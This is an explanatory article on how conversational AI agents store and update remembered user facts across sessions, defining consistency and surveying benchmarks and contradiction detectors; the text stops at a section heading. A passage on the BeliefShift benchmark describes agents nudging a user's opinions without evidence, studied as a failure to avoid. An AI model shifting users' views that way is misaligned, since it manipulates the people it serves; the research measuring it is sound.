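# Consistency of remembered user facts and persona across sessions in conversational AI: how it is defined and measured

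## How a conversational agent remembers a user between sessions

A conversational agent is a program that talks with people in ordinary language. The best-known examples, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, run on large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text how to continue a given text. Researchers call one continuous conversation a session, and the next session may start within the hour or months later. Many agents now carry information about a user from one session to the next, such as the user's diet, home town, or manager's name.

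Because of how language models work, a conversational agent relies on notes to remember a user between sessions. People move house, change jobs, recover from illnesses and sometimes misspeak, so these notes can contradict each other or stop being true. How often that happens, and how much it harms the agent's answers, depends on how the notes are made.

### Why a model starts each conversation from nothing

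Training fixes a model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, and talking to a user does not change them. Anything the model is to use about a particular person must therefore be in the text sent with the request. OpenAI's developer guide *Conversation state* describes each request as "independent and stateless", and Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* states that the developer sends the full history every time. This resending is necessary even within a single session. In OpenAI's example, a knock-knock joke, the model can respond sensibly to the word "Orange" only because the developer also sends the opening line and the model's own "Who's there?"

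OpenAI and Anthropic also offer to store the transcript on their servers. OpenAI can keep a conversation with no fixed expiry date, while a thread in Anthropic's version, which is still in beta, can expire five minutes after the last request. Storing the transcript this way saves the developer some work but changes little for the model. When a developer chains responses together, OpenAI still bills all the earlier input as input.

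A model can handle only a limited amount of text in one request. Developers measure this limit, the context window, in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and it covers the input, the output and any reasoning the model writes in between. A new session starts with an empty window, apart from what the surrounding software puts there. To carry memory between sessions, the software therefore saves text elsewhere and puts it back in the window. The saved text is the memory store, and one item in it, usually a short sentence such as "lives in Leeds", is a memory entry. Once in the window, an entry is ordinary text, with nothing to mark it as wrong if it is.

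### From a session to an answer

This section uses the example of an invented user, Ana, who talks to the same agent in five sessions and mentions a few things about herself.

| Session | What Ana says about herself |
|---|---|
| 1 | She lives in Leeds, cycles to work, was born in Cork and drinks coffee at work |
| 2 | She drinks tea at home |
| 3 | She has signed a lease on a flat in Bristol |
| 4 | She has broken a leg |
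| 5 | She was born in Dublin |

Most systems begin by having a language model read the transcript of a session and write out the statements that seem worth keeping. *Thinking Ahead* (2026), which describes a typical system, calls for "short, atomic statements" about such things as demographics, preferences and plans. The annotation rules of *DyadMem* (2026), a benchmark for long-term memory, forbid joining two independent facts in one entry, though the actions and outcome of a single event may share one. If the entry for a user named Ana were "lives in Leeds and cycles to work", for example, a move to Bristol would make half of it false.

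Extraction also leaves things out. In *MemReader* (2026), the model first judges whether a remark has lasting value and is complete. It then writes the remark to memory, searches older entries, sets the remark aside until more is known, or ignores it. Anthropic lets Claude save things unprompted or at the user's request, but Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* lists topics that Claude never stores, including criminal history and immigration status. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) points out that if a system searches only its extracted facts and never the original conversations, it cannot recover what the extractor left out when answering a question.

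The entries then go into a database, often with a date. Some systems use a graph instead of a list. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) presents both a plain version, which stores sentences, and a graph version, which stores people, places and things as nodes joined by labelled links, such as a "lives_in" link from Ana to Leeds.

A new statement may affect an old one, so many systems include a step that revises stored facts. The base version of Mem0 retrieves the ten stored entries most similar to each new statement, and a language model decides whether to add an entry, change or delete an existing one, or do nothing. Other systems revise in batches. The system in *Thinking Ahead* merges related facts after every fifty new ones. Mem0 has since dropped revision, and the algorithm in its *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) only adds new facts to the old ones.

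When Ana returns with a question, the system selects entries to show the model, a step called retrieval. It usually does this with embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed from texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system computes an embedding for the question and fetches the entries whose embeddings are closest. If Ana asks after session 4 how to get to the office on Monday, "Cycles to work" is an obvious match. "Has broken a leg" matters more, but the system is less likely to fetch it because it resembles the question less.

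Finally, the system puts the retrieved entries into the context window with Ana's message, and the model answers. *Keep Me Updated! Memory Management in Long-term Conversations* (2022) describes this cycle in compact notation. The agent's next reply depends on the current dialogue D and the memory M, a set of sentences from earlier sessions. At the end of the session, a summariser turns D into new sentences S, and the system combines M and S into M′, the memory for the next session.

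### Where the vocabulary comes from

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from work on chit-chat that predates today's models. Chatbots trained on the conversations of thousands of different people lacked a consistent personality. *Personalizing Dialogue Agents* (Zhang, Dinan and colleagues, 2018) addressed this with a persona, at least five short sentences describing a character. One example is a vegetarian who likes swimming and whose father used to work for Ford. Crowdworkers wrote 1,155 personas. Other workers then chatted in pairs, each playing a persona, and produced the 10,907 dialogues of the Persona-Chat dataset. A third group reworded the personas so that a model could not succeed by matching vocabulary alone.

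Zhang and colleagues also asked people to rate consistency from 1 to 5, giving "I have a dog" followed by "I have no pets" as an example of inconsistency. Human partners scored 4.36. A model that generated its own sentences scored 3.14 with a persona and 2.98 without, across 100 conversations each, but the ratings varied so widely that the difference could well be due to chance. The persona was detectable in another test, in which raters saw two profiles and had to pick their partner's. They chose correctly 72% of the time when the model had a persona and 51% when it had none, which is no better than guessing. In a smaller experiment, the researchers predicted a human speaker's profile from the dialogue with 94.3% accuracy, a task from which the extraction of user facts from a session later developed.

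Persona-Chat conversations lasted one session. *Beyond Goldfish Memory* (Xu, Szlam and Weston, 2021) extended them to as many as five in a dataset called Multi-Session Chat. The first session came from Persona-Chat. For each later session, crowdworkers played the same two roles and pretended that between one hour and seven days had passed. Nobody could reread everything, so between sessions another worker summarized the important points about each speaker. These summaries extended the original personas, so each speaker's persona, which had been a fixed description written in advance, now grew out of what the speakers said. In the literature, "persona" can still mean a description of either the user or the agent.

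Xu and colleagues then trained a model to write such notes turn by turn, with the option of writing nothing, as the human annotators had done for 42% of turns. They tested how much the notes helped using perplexity, a measure of how improbable a model finds the words a person really wrote, where lower is better. On the opening messages of second sessions, a model scored 9.96 with no history, 7.55 with the earlier dialogue, 7.44 with the machine-written notes, and 6.98 with the human-written notes. According to people who chatted with the systems, the note-taking model that did best on this measure referred to the other speaker's earlier topics in 33.8% of its replies, against 14.5% for BlenderBot, Facebook's chatbot of the time.

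These ratings gave agents credit for bringing up the past without checking whether they recalled it correctly. The dataset also could not test the harder case of facts that change, because a fact in Multi-Session Chat stays fixed once stored, as *Keep Me Updated! Memory Management in Long-term Conversations* observed the following year. The dataset is still in use, for instance in *Interactive Memory Learning for Long-Term Conversations* (2026), but a high score on it does not show how a system would handle a change such as Ana's new flat.

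### Language models as judges

Someone has to read an agent's answers to check whether its facts are right, and benchmarks can contain thousands of answers. The older automatic method counts the words an answer shares with a reference answer, but it works badly here because it can score a wrong answer above a correct one. For example, suppose the question is what Ana drinks at work and the reference answer is "Ana drinks coffee at work". The wrong answer "Ana drinks tea at work" shares four of its five words with the reference and scores 0.8 on F1, a common measure of word overlap that ranges from 0 to 1, while the correct answer "Coffee" scores 0.33.

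Researchers have therefore turned to the LLM judge, a language model that scores another system's output against written instructions. The judge typically receives the question, the reference answer and the system's answer, and returns a grade or a verdict such as right or wrong. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) proposed the idea for chatbots and compared the verdicts with those of 58 experts and thousands of ordinary users. Strong models agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as the experts agreed with each other. Since then, some groups have trained models specifically for judging, and *FairJudge* (2026) surveys many of them. Judges make errors, and their verdicts can vary from run to run, so Chhikara and colleagues scored every system ten times and reported the average.

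### Replaying everything, or keeping one summary

Storing entries and retrieving them needs some justification, because there are simpler ways to bring past sessions into the context window. The simplest is to include the whole history. This keeps every remark in its original order, so the model sees both what Ana said about Leeds and what she said about Bristol, and must work out what they mean together.

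Chhikara and colleagues compared replaying the full conversation with retrieving stored sentences from Mem0, their company's memory product. They used LoCoMo, a set of ten long conversations of about 26,000 tokens each, with some 200 questions per conversation. An LLM judge marked 72.9% of answers correct with full replay, 66.9% with Mem0's stored sentences and 68.4% with its graph version. The slowest 5% of answers took at least 17 seconds with replay and at least 1.4 seconds with the stored sentences, which put fewer than 1,800 tokens into the context window. The company was testing its own product, so its finding that replay was more accurate is easier to believe. Every conversation fitted into the context window, which favoured replay.

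The 2026 version of Mem0 reaches 92.5% on the same benchmark with about 7,000 tokens per question. Mem0 reports no full-replay accuracy for comparison, so it is unclear which method is now more accurate. The same system scores 48.6% on histories of ten million tokens, which are harder to replay in full.

A compromise is to store the raw messages and retrieve only those most similar to the current question. *Memory Makes the Difference* (2026) retrieves 100 turns per question. Turns in one of its datasets average 317 tokens, so 100 of them total about 32,000 tokens, more than an entire LoCoMo conversation.

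The other simple method keeps a single running summary. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Recursively Summarizing Enables Long-Term Dialogue Memory in Large Language Models*, start with an empty memory. When session i ends, the model receives that session's text Sᵢ, the previous memory Mᵢ₋₁ and a fixed instruction P, and writes a new memory of at most twenty sentences:

Mᵢ = LLM(Sᵢ, Mᵢ₋₁, P)

When the model answers, its input is the latest memory and the current session. The memory of Ana would be a paragraph or so that the model rewrites five times, with no separate entries to retrieve.

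Wang and colleagues tested summaries on Multi-Session Chat, where every history was short enough to replay in full. GPT-4 rated the replies' consistency at 84.8 out of 100 when the model was given the summary and 75.5 when it was given the plain history. Human raters also favored the summary, by 1.45 to 1.32 on a scale from 0 to 2. Replay did better on LoCoMo, but the two experiments tested different things. LoCoMo questions call for particular facts, which may be lost when a history is condensed, whereas the ratings of Wang and colleagues concern the general quality of a reply, which a short, tidy memory may well improve.

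The researchers also checked the summaries of 100 dialogues for mistakes. They found invented facts in 2.7% of the content, confused relationships in 3.2% and missing details in 3.9%. In one case, a user had named a documentary, *The Social Dilemma*, as the best film on Netflix, and the summary recorded that the user enjoys watching TV. These rates are low, but they come from conversations of no more than five sessions. Each new memory draws only on the latest session and the previous memory, so a detail that is left out once is lost unless the user repeats it. Over a year of daily use, there are many more chances for this to happen.

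ChatGPT has moved from a list of entries towards something like this second method. Its first memory feature, in April 2024, wrote individual notes, usually on a strong cue such as a request to remember a trip. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a June 2026 announcement, says that such notes "go stale" and describes a background process that draws on many past chats and rewrites its stored memories. After a trip, for example, the process changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to a statement that the user went. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the current version continually updates a broad summary, and some users can still switch back to the explicit list. In OpenAI's own tests, as reported in Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, and accuracy over the long term rose from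 52.2% to 75.1%.

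## What it means for remembered facts to be consistent

OpenAI's published accuracy figures for ChatGPT's memory count correct answers, but an answer can be wrong for several reasons. The system may have recorded a remark incorrectly or kept two contradictory entries, the user's circumstances may have changed since the remark, or the model may have ignored a correct entry it was given. Researchers use "consistency" to mean the absence of any one of these faults, although a system free of one can still have many instances of another.

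### Four kinds of agreement

In the narrowest sense, a store is consistent when its entries agree with each other, which anyone can check using the store alone. Two entries conflict when they give different answers to the same question about the user. The conflict is a contradiction when they cannot both be true at the same time. Ana's "born in Cork" and "born in Dublin" contradict each other, whereas "drinks coffee at work" and "drinks tea at home" conflict as answers to what she drinks but can both be true. This check is easy to pass, since an empty store passes it, and so does a store that keeps only the latest remark on each topic, whether or not that remark was right.

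Entries should also agree with what the user said. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that checks each stage of the memory process separately, lists the facts a system should extract from the dialogues and pairs each fact that changes with its replacement. In one example, a user says that a recent fascination with parrots has made them reconsider an earlier dislike, but the system stores "Dislikes parrots". If nothing else in the store contradicts this entry, only a comparison with the transcript will reveal the error.

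An entry can agree with the transcript and still conflict with the user state, which is what is true of the user at a given moment, whether or not the user has said it. An outdated fact is an entry that was true when the system stored it but is no longer true. If Ana moved without telling the agent, "lives in Leeds" would be false even though it matched everything she had said and every other entry in the store.

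Finally, replies should agree with the stored entries. The store may hold a correct note about Ana's broken leg while the agent still plans her ride to work. For this reason, Chen and colleagues separate errors in the memory from errors in the generated answer. A reply can also agree with an outdated entry, so Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, judge replies against the user's current state. Each of their questions comes with facts that the reply must include and outdated or deleted facts that it must leave out. If a user has grown bored with Christopher Nolan's films, an agent loses marks for recommending one.

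The table shows how one of these kinds of agreement can hold while another fails. In each row, the agent has one or two entries about Ana and gives one reply.

| Entries and reply | Entries agree with each other | Entries agree with what Ana said | Entries match her present state | Reply agrees with the entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Born in Cork" and "Born in Dublin"; the agent mentions both | No | Yes | No | Yes |
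| "Lives in Leeds", after a move Ana never mentioned; the agent answers "Leeds" | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Drinks tea at work", a mix-up of sessions 1 and 2; the agent answers "tea" | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| "Lives in Bristol", stored when Ana had only signed the lease; she has since moved, and the agent answers "Bristol" | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Has broken a leg"; the agent suggests cycling on Monday | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

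In the Bristol row, the system guessed from a lease that the user's address had changed, and the guess happened to become true later.

### Validity depends on the question

An entry can be true and still be the wrong one to use, as "drinks coffee at work" is when Ana asks for something to drink at home. Tao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MemConflict*, therefore judge an entry as a possible answer to a particular question. They take the idea from research on information quality, where information counts as good only if it fits the task in hand. A memory is valid for a question if it meets three conditions:

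- It is temporally valid, meaning that it matches the user's true state when someone asks the question.
- It is factually correct, meaning that it remains the true value even if the user has also said something that contradicts it.
- It is contextually applicable, meaning that it suits the circumstances that the question specifies.

Each condition gives rise to a type of conflict. In a dynamic conflict, the user's state has changed, and a later true statement replaces an earlier one. Tao and colleagues build these from seven attributes that change over a person's life, including residence, marital status, employment and health. In a static conflict, the attribute cannot change, as with a birthplace. A simulated user first gives the true value, then gives a false one in a much later session. In a conditional conflict, several values are true, each under its own condition. Tao and colleagues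 give the example of a user who prefers coffee in the morning and milk in the evening.

They write the choice of the right answer as a formula:

v*(α, qₜ | Hₜ) = argmax F(v | α, Hₜ, qₜ), taken over every v in C(α, Hₜ)

Here Hₜ is the history up to and including session t, and qₜ is a question about an attribute α, such as the user's home city, asked right after that session. C(α, Hₜ) is the set of candidate values for α in the history, and F scores how valid a candidate v is for qₜ. The argmax is the candidate with the highest score, written v*.

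After session 3, Ana's home could be Leeds or Bristol, and Bristol is correct if the lease reflects a real move. After session 5, her birthplace could be Cork or Dublin, and Cork is correct because MemConflict counts the later mention as false. For what she drinks at home, the correct answer is tea rather than coffee. In practice, MemConflict reverses its conditional questions. It would name tea and ask when Ana drinks it, so that a system cannot score by repeating the most recent preference.

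A valid entry must also be about the right person, which the three conditions presuppose. The history contains true facts about other people, such as a relative's birthplace, and a system may mistake one of these for a fact about the user.

F has no formula. Its values come from the script behind the simulated conversations, and Tao and colleagues construct each question so that exactly one candidate is correct. Someone who already knows the truth about the user can therefore use the definition to identify the right answer, but it gives an agent no method for finding it. That is enough for a benchmark, and on this one, static conflicts were hardest on average for the six memory systems tested.

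### Changes that the user never announces

MemConflict's simulated users state each change of circumstance outright. Real people often mention only a new landlord or a hospital appointment, and the listener has to work out what else must have changed. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) defines this harder case by describing the user as a set of attributes whose values change over time. The agent never sees these values directly and has only the user's occasional remarks as evidence for them.

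A conflict is explicit if the user marks an old fact as no longer true, as in "I no longer live in Leeds" or "actually, I now live in Bristol". For an implicit conflict, Chao and colleagues require two axioms. Let mₒ be an old remark that supports a value vₒ(a) for some attribute a, mₙ the new remark, and K general knowledge about the world.

The axiom of belief incompatibility requires the new remark to rule out the old value, given what everyone knows about the world:

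K, mₙ ⊨ ¬vₒ(a)

The symbol ⊨ means "implies" and ¬ means "not". The axiom of non-explicit invalidation requires that no remark after mₒ, up to and including mₙ, openly denies the old value, corrects it or calls it obsolete. This excludes cases where the user states the change in mₙ itself, and cases where a remark between mₒ and mₙ has already settled it, since the agent would then have nothing left to infer.

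Chao and colleagues divide implicit conflicts into two types according to which attribute the new remark changes. In a co-referential conflict, or Type I, both remarks concern the same attribute. For example, a Seattle resident later talks about arranging the utilities at a new flat in Portland. In a propagated conflict, or Type II, the new remark changes a related attribute, and because of that change the old value of the first attribute can no longer hold. For example, a user who enjoys cycling to work every day later reports breaking a leg playing basketball, without mentioning the commute. In a less direct case, a user who had settled into life in Portland later complains that relentless dry heat has driven a bark scorpion indoors and into a boot. The agent has to infer from the desert wildlife that the user has changed cities.

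"Implies" is a little too strong for the scorpion example. The user might be on holiday in Arizona, just as someone who sets up utilities in Portland might be doing it for a student daughter. General knowledge makes a move likely in both cases but doesn't prove it. Human experts checked all 400 of STALE's scenarios, so the intended reading is presumably the natural one, but an agent that said the user had probably moved, and that it would want to check, would also be reasoning well.

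Whether a conflict is co-referential or propagated also depends on how a person's life is divided into attributes. STALE lists 104 attributes, with separate ones for the user's city and for climate and weather, so the scorpion remark is a propagated conflict. It would be co-referential if the list had a single attribute for the user's surroundings. The distinction is still useful because a system that looks for conflicts only among entries on the same topic will miss the broken leg, and nearly every system that Chao and colleagues tested did worse on propagated conflicts.

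### Ana's five sessions under both definitions

Both definitions apply to what Ana has said, but they sort her remarks differently.

| Earlier and later remark | MemConflict | STALE |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in Leeds; has signed a lease in Bristol | Dynamic conflict, and Bristol is valid | Implicit conflict over the same attribute (Type I) |
| Cycles to work; has signed a lease in Bristol | No conflict over the commute | Implicit conflict through a related attribute (Type II), if her job is in Leeds |
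| Cycles to work; has broken a leg | No conflict over the commute | Implicit conflict through a related attribute (Type II) |
| Drinks coffee at work; drinks tea at home | Conditional conflict, and each is valid in its place | No conflict, since both remain true |
| Born in Cork; born in Dublin | Static conflict, and Cork is valid | Meets both axioms (Type I), with Dublin displacing Cork |

MemConflict's formula compares values of a single attribute, and Ana has given only one value for how she travels to work, so the formula selects "cycles" despite her leg injury. Tao and colleagues would record the injury only as a change in her health. STALE's definition covers more because it follows the consequences from one attribute to another. It doesn't cover the remarks about coffee and tea, though, because neither invalidates the other, and an agent can still err by keeping one and dropping the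 other.

The two definitions give opposite answers about Ana's birthplace. "Born in Dublin" rules out "born in Cork", and Ana never said that she was correcting herself, so her remarks satisfy both of STALE's axioms. The axioms always treat the older belief as the invalid one. Chao and colleagues wrote them for circumstances that change, and their list of attributes does not include birthplace, so the benchmark never tests this problem, though a deployed agent would have to handle it.

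### Which birthplace is the mistake?

Logicians who study belief change have long distinguished revision from update. Belief revision corrects a description of a world that has stayed the same, while belief update records that the world has changed (Aravanis and Koutras, 2026, *Selective Credibility-Limited Belief Update*). Ana's move to a new flat calls for an update. Her birthplace cannot change, so a conflicting statement about it, which may be a slip of the tongue, calls for a revision at most.

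The classic theories of both give priority to new information. *Belief Revision and Rational Inference* notes that this rule is "obviously not the right one in every situation", and that the theory assumes the agent has some good reason to prefer the new information. Later theories let an agent reject new information, or accept only part of it, when it is not credible. In Tao and colleagues' static conflicts, by contrast, the later mention is always the false one.

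In their survey *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents*, Nguyen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) sort conflicts into a new state that replaces an old one, a correction by the user, and statements that hold in different contexts. They warn against replacing these distinctions with a single rule that the newest entry wins. Their scheme resembles MemConflict's, except that it has a category for later mentions that are right where MemConflict has one for later mentions that are wrong. Both cases are stored as a pair of dated entries. If Ana is as likely to misspeak in session 1 as in session 5, the dates can't show which mention was the mistake. A phrase such as "I had that wrong before" would settle it, if the extraction step kept the phrase.

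An agent that cannot tell which answer is right can ask the user. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer*, count both MemConflict and STALE among the benchmarks that assume one recoverable answer. Their own benchmark, TANGLE, has 541 cases in which the evidence does not support a single answer. In some, a preference depends on a context that the question leaves open. In others, a habit keeps changing back and forth, or different sources disagree. Ana's case does not quite fit the last group, because she is the only source for her birthplace, but the agent faces the same problem. TANGLE scores responses separately on noticing the conflict, explaining it, showing the right degree of confidence, asking a useful question and staying faithful to the memories.

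Yang and colleagues gave five models all the relevant memories, so storage and retrieval could not cause the errors. The models were better at noticing conflicts than at responding sensibly to them, and every model was weakest at asking the user a question. On habits that keep changing, the average score for asking was below 0.7 out of 4. The scoring always rewards a question, even when a reply like "if it's a workday, coffee; otherwise tea" would be adequate, so the low scores slightly overstate the weakness. The gap between noticing conflicts and responding to them is harder to attribute to the scoring.

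Whether the agent should interrupt the user with a question depends on how much the answer matters to the task. If Ana wants help with a passport form, the agent should ask where she was born. If she wants a birthday poem, it can leave the birthplace out. Yang and colleagues build this into a procedure in which the model first picks an action, such as committing to an answer, giving a conditional one, asking, or checking a source, and then writes the reply. They instruct the model to choose the least cautious action that the evidence supports, and to take more care when a mistake would be more serious.

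The agent can ask about a contradiction only if the memory system has kept both entries. When memory systems had to extract the facts from dialogues themselves, Letta preserved the full conflict in 91.7% of Yang and colleagues' cases, Mem0 in 69.1% and MemOS in 46.2%. A system that deletes one of two contradictory entries makes its store consistent, but it may delete the true entry and leave the agent no reason to ask.

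*BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) also does not rely on a single right value when a user contradicts an earlier position. The benchmark tracks simulated users' opinions on health, politics, personal values and products over 10 to 50 sessions. An agent gets full credit if it openly acknowledges the contradiction and tries to reconcile the two statements, and partial credit if it acknowledges the contradiction only implicitly. By that standard, "You told me Cork before. Which is right?" is a good reply.

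Opinions differ from birthplaces and addresses because the agent may itself change them. Myakala and colleagues distinguish a user who changes position after learning something new from one whom the agent has nudged without offering evidence. The agent should follow the first kind of change and avoid causing the second. In their experiments, the older models that followed real revisions well tended to resist drift poorly. With access to past sessions, GPT-4o scored 0.83 for tracking revisions and 0.61 for resisting drift, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.74 and 0.81.

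The drift score is doubtful, however. It compares the direction in which the agent's estimate of the user's opinion moves with the direction in which the opinion really moves, and subtracts the similarity from 1. When the user's opinion doesn't change, there is no movement to compare, so the formula gives exactly 1 no matter how far the agent's estimate has moved. The published scores are between 0.57 and 0.81, so either the opinions changed in sessions designed to keep them fixed, or Myakala and colleagues calculated something other than their formula. The distinction between revision and drift is sound, but these scores are weak evidence of a trade-off between the two.

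### Does a broken leg end a habit?

Chao and colleagues sensibly describe the injury in their cycling example as invalidating the "near-term applicability" of the old memory, but their axiom goes further and requires the new remark to make the old value false. The two can be reconciled if the value carries a date. Ana does not cycle to work this month, but she may well resume in the spring. If an agent applies the axiom by deleting "cycles to work", it will have lost the habit by then, and Ana is unlikely to announce that her leg has healed. STALE cannot catch this mistake because, as Chao and colleagues acknowledge, each of its scenarios contains a single change and no recovery.

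*LifeFuse-Mem* (2026) uses the term "temporary overwrite" for when a system loses a permanent fact by recording a passing circumstance in its place. For instance, a one-off instruction could permanently replace an agent's standing rule to ask for confirmation before it acts outside the conversation.

*HABIT-Bench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) defines a habit as a default that has a scope, exceptions, a period of validity and the user's endorsement. Under this definition, Ana's broken leg is an exception, so "cycles to work" is still true of what she normally does. Endorsement matters because an agent's own suggestions can end up in the record. If the agent recommends the bus and Ana never takes up the suggestion, taking the bus is not her habit.

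Some HABIT-Bench questions are about the past. One asks for two of a user's financial routines as of May 2023, although the history already shows the routines that replaced them in 2025. The correct answer is then an outdated fact, as Leeds would be if Ana asked where she lived when she used to cycle to work. A memory store therefore has to keep old facts and mark them as old, as well as match the user's present state.

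Whether two remembered facts contradict each other also depends on their dates and labels. "Lives in Bristol" contradicts "lives in Leeds" but not "lived in Leeds until the move". In *HabitusMem* (2026), each record contains what holds about the user, where it applies and whether it still holds, and a preference that the user has withdrawn stays in the store, marked as withdrawn. This lets the agent recognise the old preference when it turns up in different words and avoid acting on it, which it could not do if the record had been deleted. *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026) describes a similar scheme in an earlier system, A-TMA, which labels memories as current, historical or transitional.

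A label still needs something to trigger it, and many facts, such as Ana's broken leg, lapse without any later remark that conflicts with them. *Some Memories Must Fade* (Vijayvargiya and Lokesh, 2026) includes such facts in a benchmark of 909 simulated users, each followed for roughly two to four years. A stable fact, such as a profession, lasts from 90 days to ten years, and a transient one, such as today's lunch, lasts from one to ten days. Facts mentioned once that last 15 to 90 days fall in between, and a broken leg would probably fit here. The benchmark also has routines, which repetition strengthens, and contested facts, whose value the user keeps revising. The system should recall a fact until it expires and answer "Unknown" afterwards.

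In Ana's case that answer applies to the leg. After three months of silence the agent does not know whether she has recovered, and "cycles to work" is again its best guess about her commute, though not a safe one. The agent also cannot tell from the entry alone how long to wait. In Vijayvargiya and Lokesh's data, the same statement could describe a lasting fact for one user and a passing one for another, and its content explained at most 36% of the variation in how durable facts were. A language model invented those users, so the exact figure depends on how it portrays people's lives, but real people also differ in this way, since someone who says "I'm off coffee" may mean for a weekend or for life.

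## Detecting contradictions between remembered statements

Agreement among the entries is the easiest of the four kinds to check automatically, since it needs no other evidence. A program compares the entries and reports those that cannot be true together. Researchers built such programs before agents kept long-term notes, because chatbots contradicted themselves even within one conversation, for example by claiming to be a lawyer in one reply and a doctor in the next.

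### Contradiction as a relation between two sentences

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. "I have three sisters" entails "I have a sister", contradicts "I am an only child" and is neutral towards "I drink espresso". In *Dialogue Natural Language Inference*, Welleck, Weston and colleagues (2018) treated chatbot consistency as an NLI problem. They considered only contradictions between two sentences, either two of the speaker's remarks or a remark and a sentence from the speaker's persona.

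Welleck and colleagues use the word "contradiction" loosely, counting two sentences as contradictory if the same persona is unlikely to say both. Being a lawyer can therefore contradict being a doctor, although one person can be both, and looking forward to a basketball game contradicts disliking sporting events. A detector trained on such pairs will flag some memory entries that are unusual together but compatible.

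Training a detector takes a great many labelled pairs, and the researchers generated the labels by rule. Crowdworkers first reduced each of 10,832 persona sentences from Persona-Chat to a triple of two things and a relation, so that "I have a pet dog" became (i, have_pet, dog). Software then attached the triples to remarks in the dialogues that mentioned the same thing or used very similar words. Two sentences with the same triple entail each other. The rules produce a contradiction in three ways:

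- They oppose the relations, as with liking and disliking cooking.
- They change the value of a relation that should have only one, such as a person's profession or home city.
- They change a number, so that three sisters become four.

Neutral pairs come from greetings and other remarks without a triple, from different facts in the same persona, and from unrelated relations such as owning a car and having a pet.

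These rules yielded 310,110 training pairs and 16,500 test pairs. Three people then labelled each test pair, and the researchers kept the 12,376 on which at least two people agreed with the rule. A quarter of the automatic test labels failed this check, and the training labels were not checked. ESIM, a neural network of the time that compares two sentences word by word, chose the right label for 88.2% of all test pairs and 92.5% of the checked ones. Another network, trained on general NLI pairs drawn from image captions, scored 47% on the checked pairs, compared with 35% for always choosing the most common label.

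ESIM reached 99.7% when it received the triples instead of the sentences. Since the rules had derived the labels from the triples, this mostly shows that the rules can be learned. It also suggests that the hard part was working out which fact a sentence expresses, which a memory system has already tried to do by the time it stores an entry.

Under these rules, Ana's two birthplaces contradict each other. Leeds and Bristol also contradict each other as her home, because a triple has no date. Her liking both coffee and tea is not a contradiction, since a person may like several drinks. If the system had stored each one as her favourite drink, they would have counted as a contradiction.

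### Rare contradictions and false alarms

The Persona-Chat pairs cover little beyond personal facts and were combined by rules rather than by people. For *I like fish, especially dolphins* (2020), Nie, Williamson and colleagues asked crowdworkers to continue existing conversations so that the last message contradicted something the same speaker had said, and to mark the earlier messages involved. Their dataset, DECODE, has 17,713 such dialogues and an equal number without a contradiction.

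Nie and colleagues compared two kinds of detector, both built on RoBERTa, a pretrained language model that they adapted to the task. One read the whole dialogue as a single text. The other paired the last message uₙ with each earlier message uᵢ from the same speaker, scored every pair with a classifier f, and took the highest score:

probability of contradiction = max f(uᵢ, uₙ)

On DECODE's own test dialogues, the whole-dialogue detector was right 96.9% of the time and the pairwise one 93.2%. On 764 conversations between people and chatbots, the pairwise detector did better, with 84.7% against 70.0%. Another test showed why. The researchers removed the contradictions from dialogues by deleting the earlier messages that conflicted with the last one. The pairwise detector recognised 78.4% of the resulting dialogues as consistent, and the whole-dialogue detector only 34.4%. The whole-dialogue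 detector had apparently learned what a crowdworker's contradictory last line looks like, and relied too little on whether anything earlier conflicted with it.

Half of the dialogues in these tests ended in a contradiction, far more than occur naturally. Annotators found 381 contradictions among the 8,933 messages in the raw chatbot conversations (about 4%). The best detector caught 74% of them (its recall), but only 24% of its roughly 1,180 alarms were correct (its precision). A memory store poses the same difficulty, because nearly all pairs of facts about a person are compatible.

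### Large language models as detectors

A large language model can detect contradictions without special training if it is given the statements and asked to look for them. In *VISTA*, Lewis, Perrault and colleagues (2025) tested several models on 500 dialogues, half of which included a chatbot contradicting itself. Given the whole dialogue, GPT-5 was right 89.4% of the time, GPT-4o 78.2% and DeepSeek-V3 72.0%. The small model Llama-3.1-8B scored 53.4%, little better than guessing, because it labelled almost every dialogue contradictory.

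VISTA, a method developed by Lewis and colleagues, splits each reply into separate claims and checks them against a list of claims from earlier turns, much as a memory system would check a new entry. GPT-5 reached only 54.2% accuracy and 15.2% recall on this task. To explain why, Lewis and colleagues describe a speaker whose brother lives out of town in one claim and in the city in another. Someone who sees only the list might think there are two brothers, but the conversation shows there is one. Accuracy rose to 86.0% when the researchers added the dialogue to the instructions. A memory entry should therefore name the person or thing it describes, and a detector does better with access to the original session.

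Tests from 2026 mostly concern documents rather than users. In *ConflictScore* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini judged whether pieces of evidence conflicted and was right in 92.8% of cases. It found 90.1% of the conflicts and wrongly reported a conflict in about 4% of the cases that had none. *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a language model that looks for conflicts as new passages enter a document store. The model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 95.0% on SICK, a set of short sentence pairs, and 81.2% on FEVER, a set of factual claims with evidence.

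That detector's recall was similar whether a contradiction appeared among five consistent claims (84.3%) or on its own (85.3%). Its precision fell from 92.1% to 81.9% with the added claims, however, because longer passages gave it more opportunities for false alarms. This is another reason to keep one fact in each entry. *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (2025) found that most models detected contradictions about a document's important statements more easily than about minor ones, and stored facts about users are mostly small details.

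### One score for a whole store

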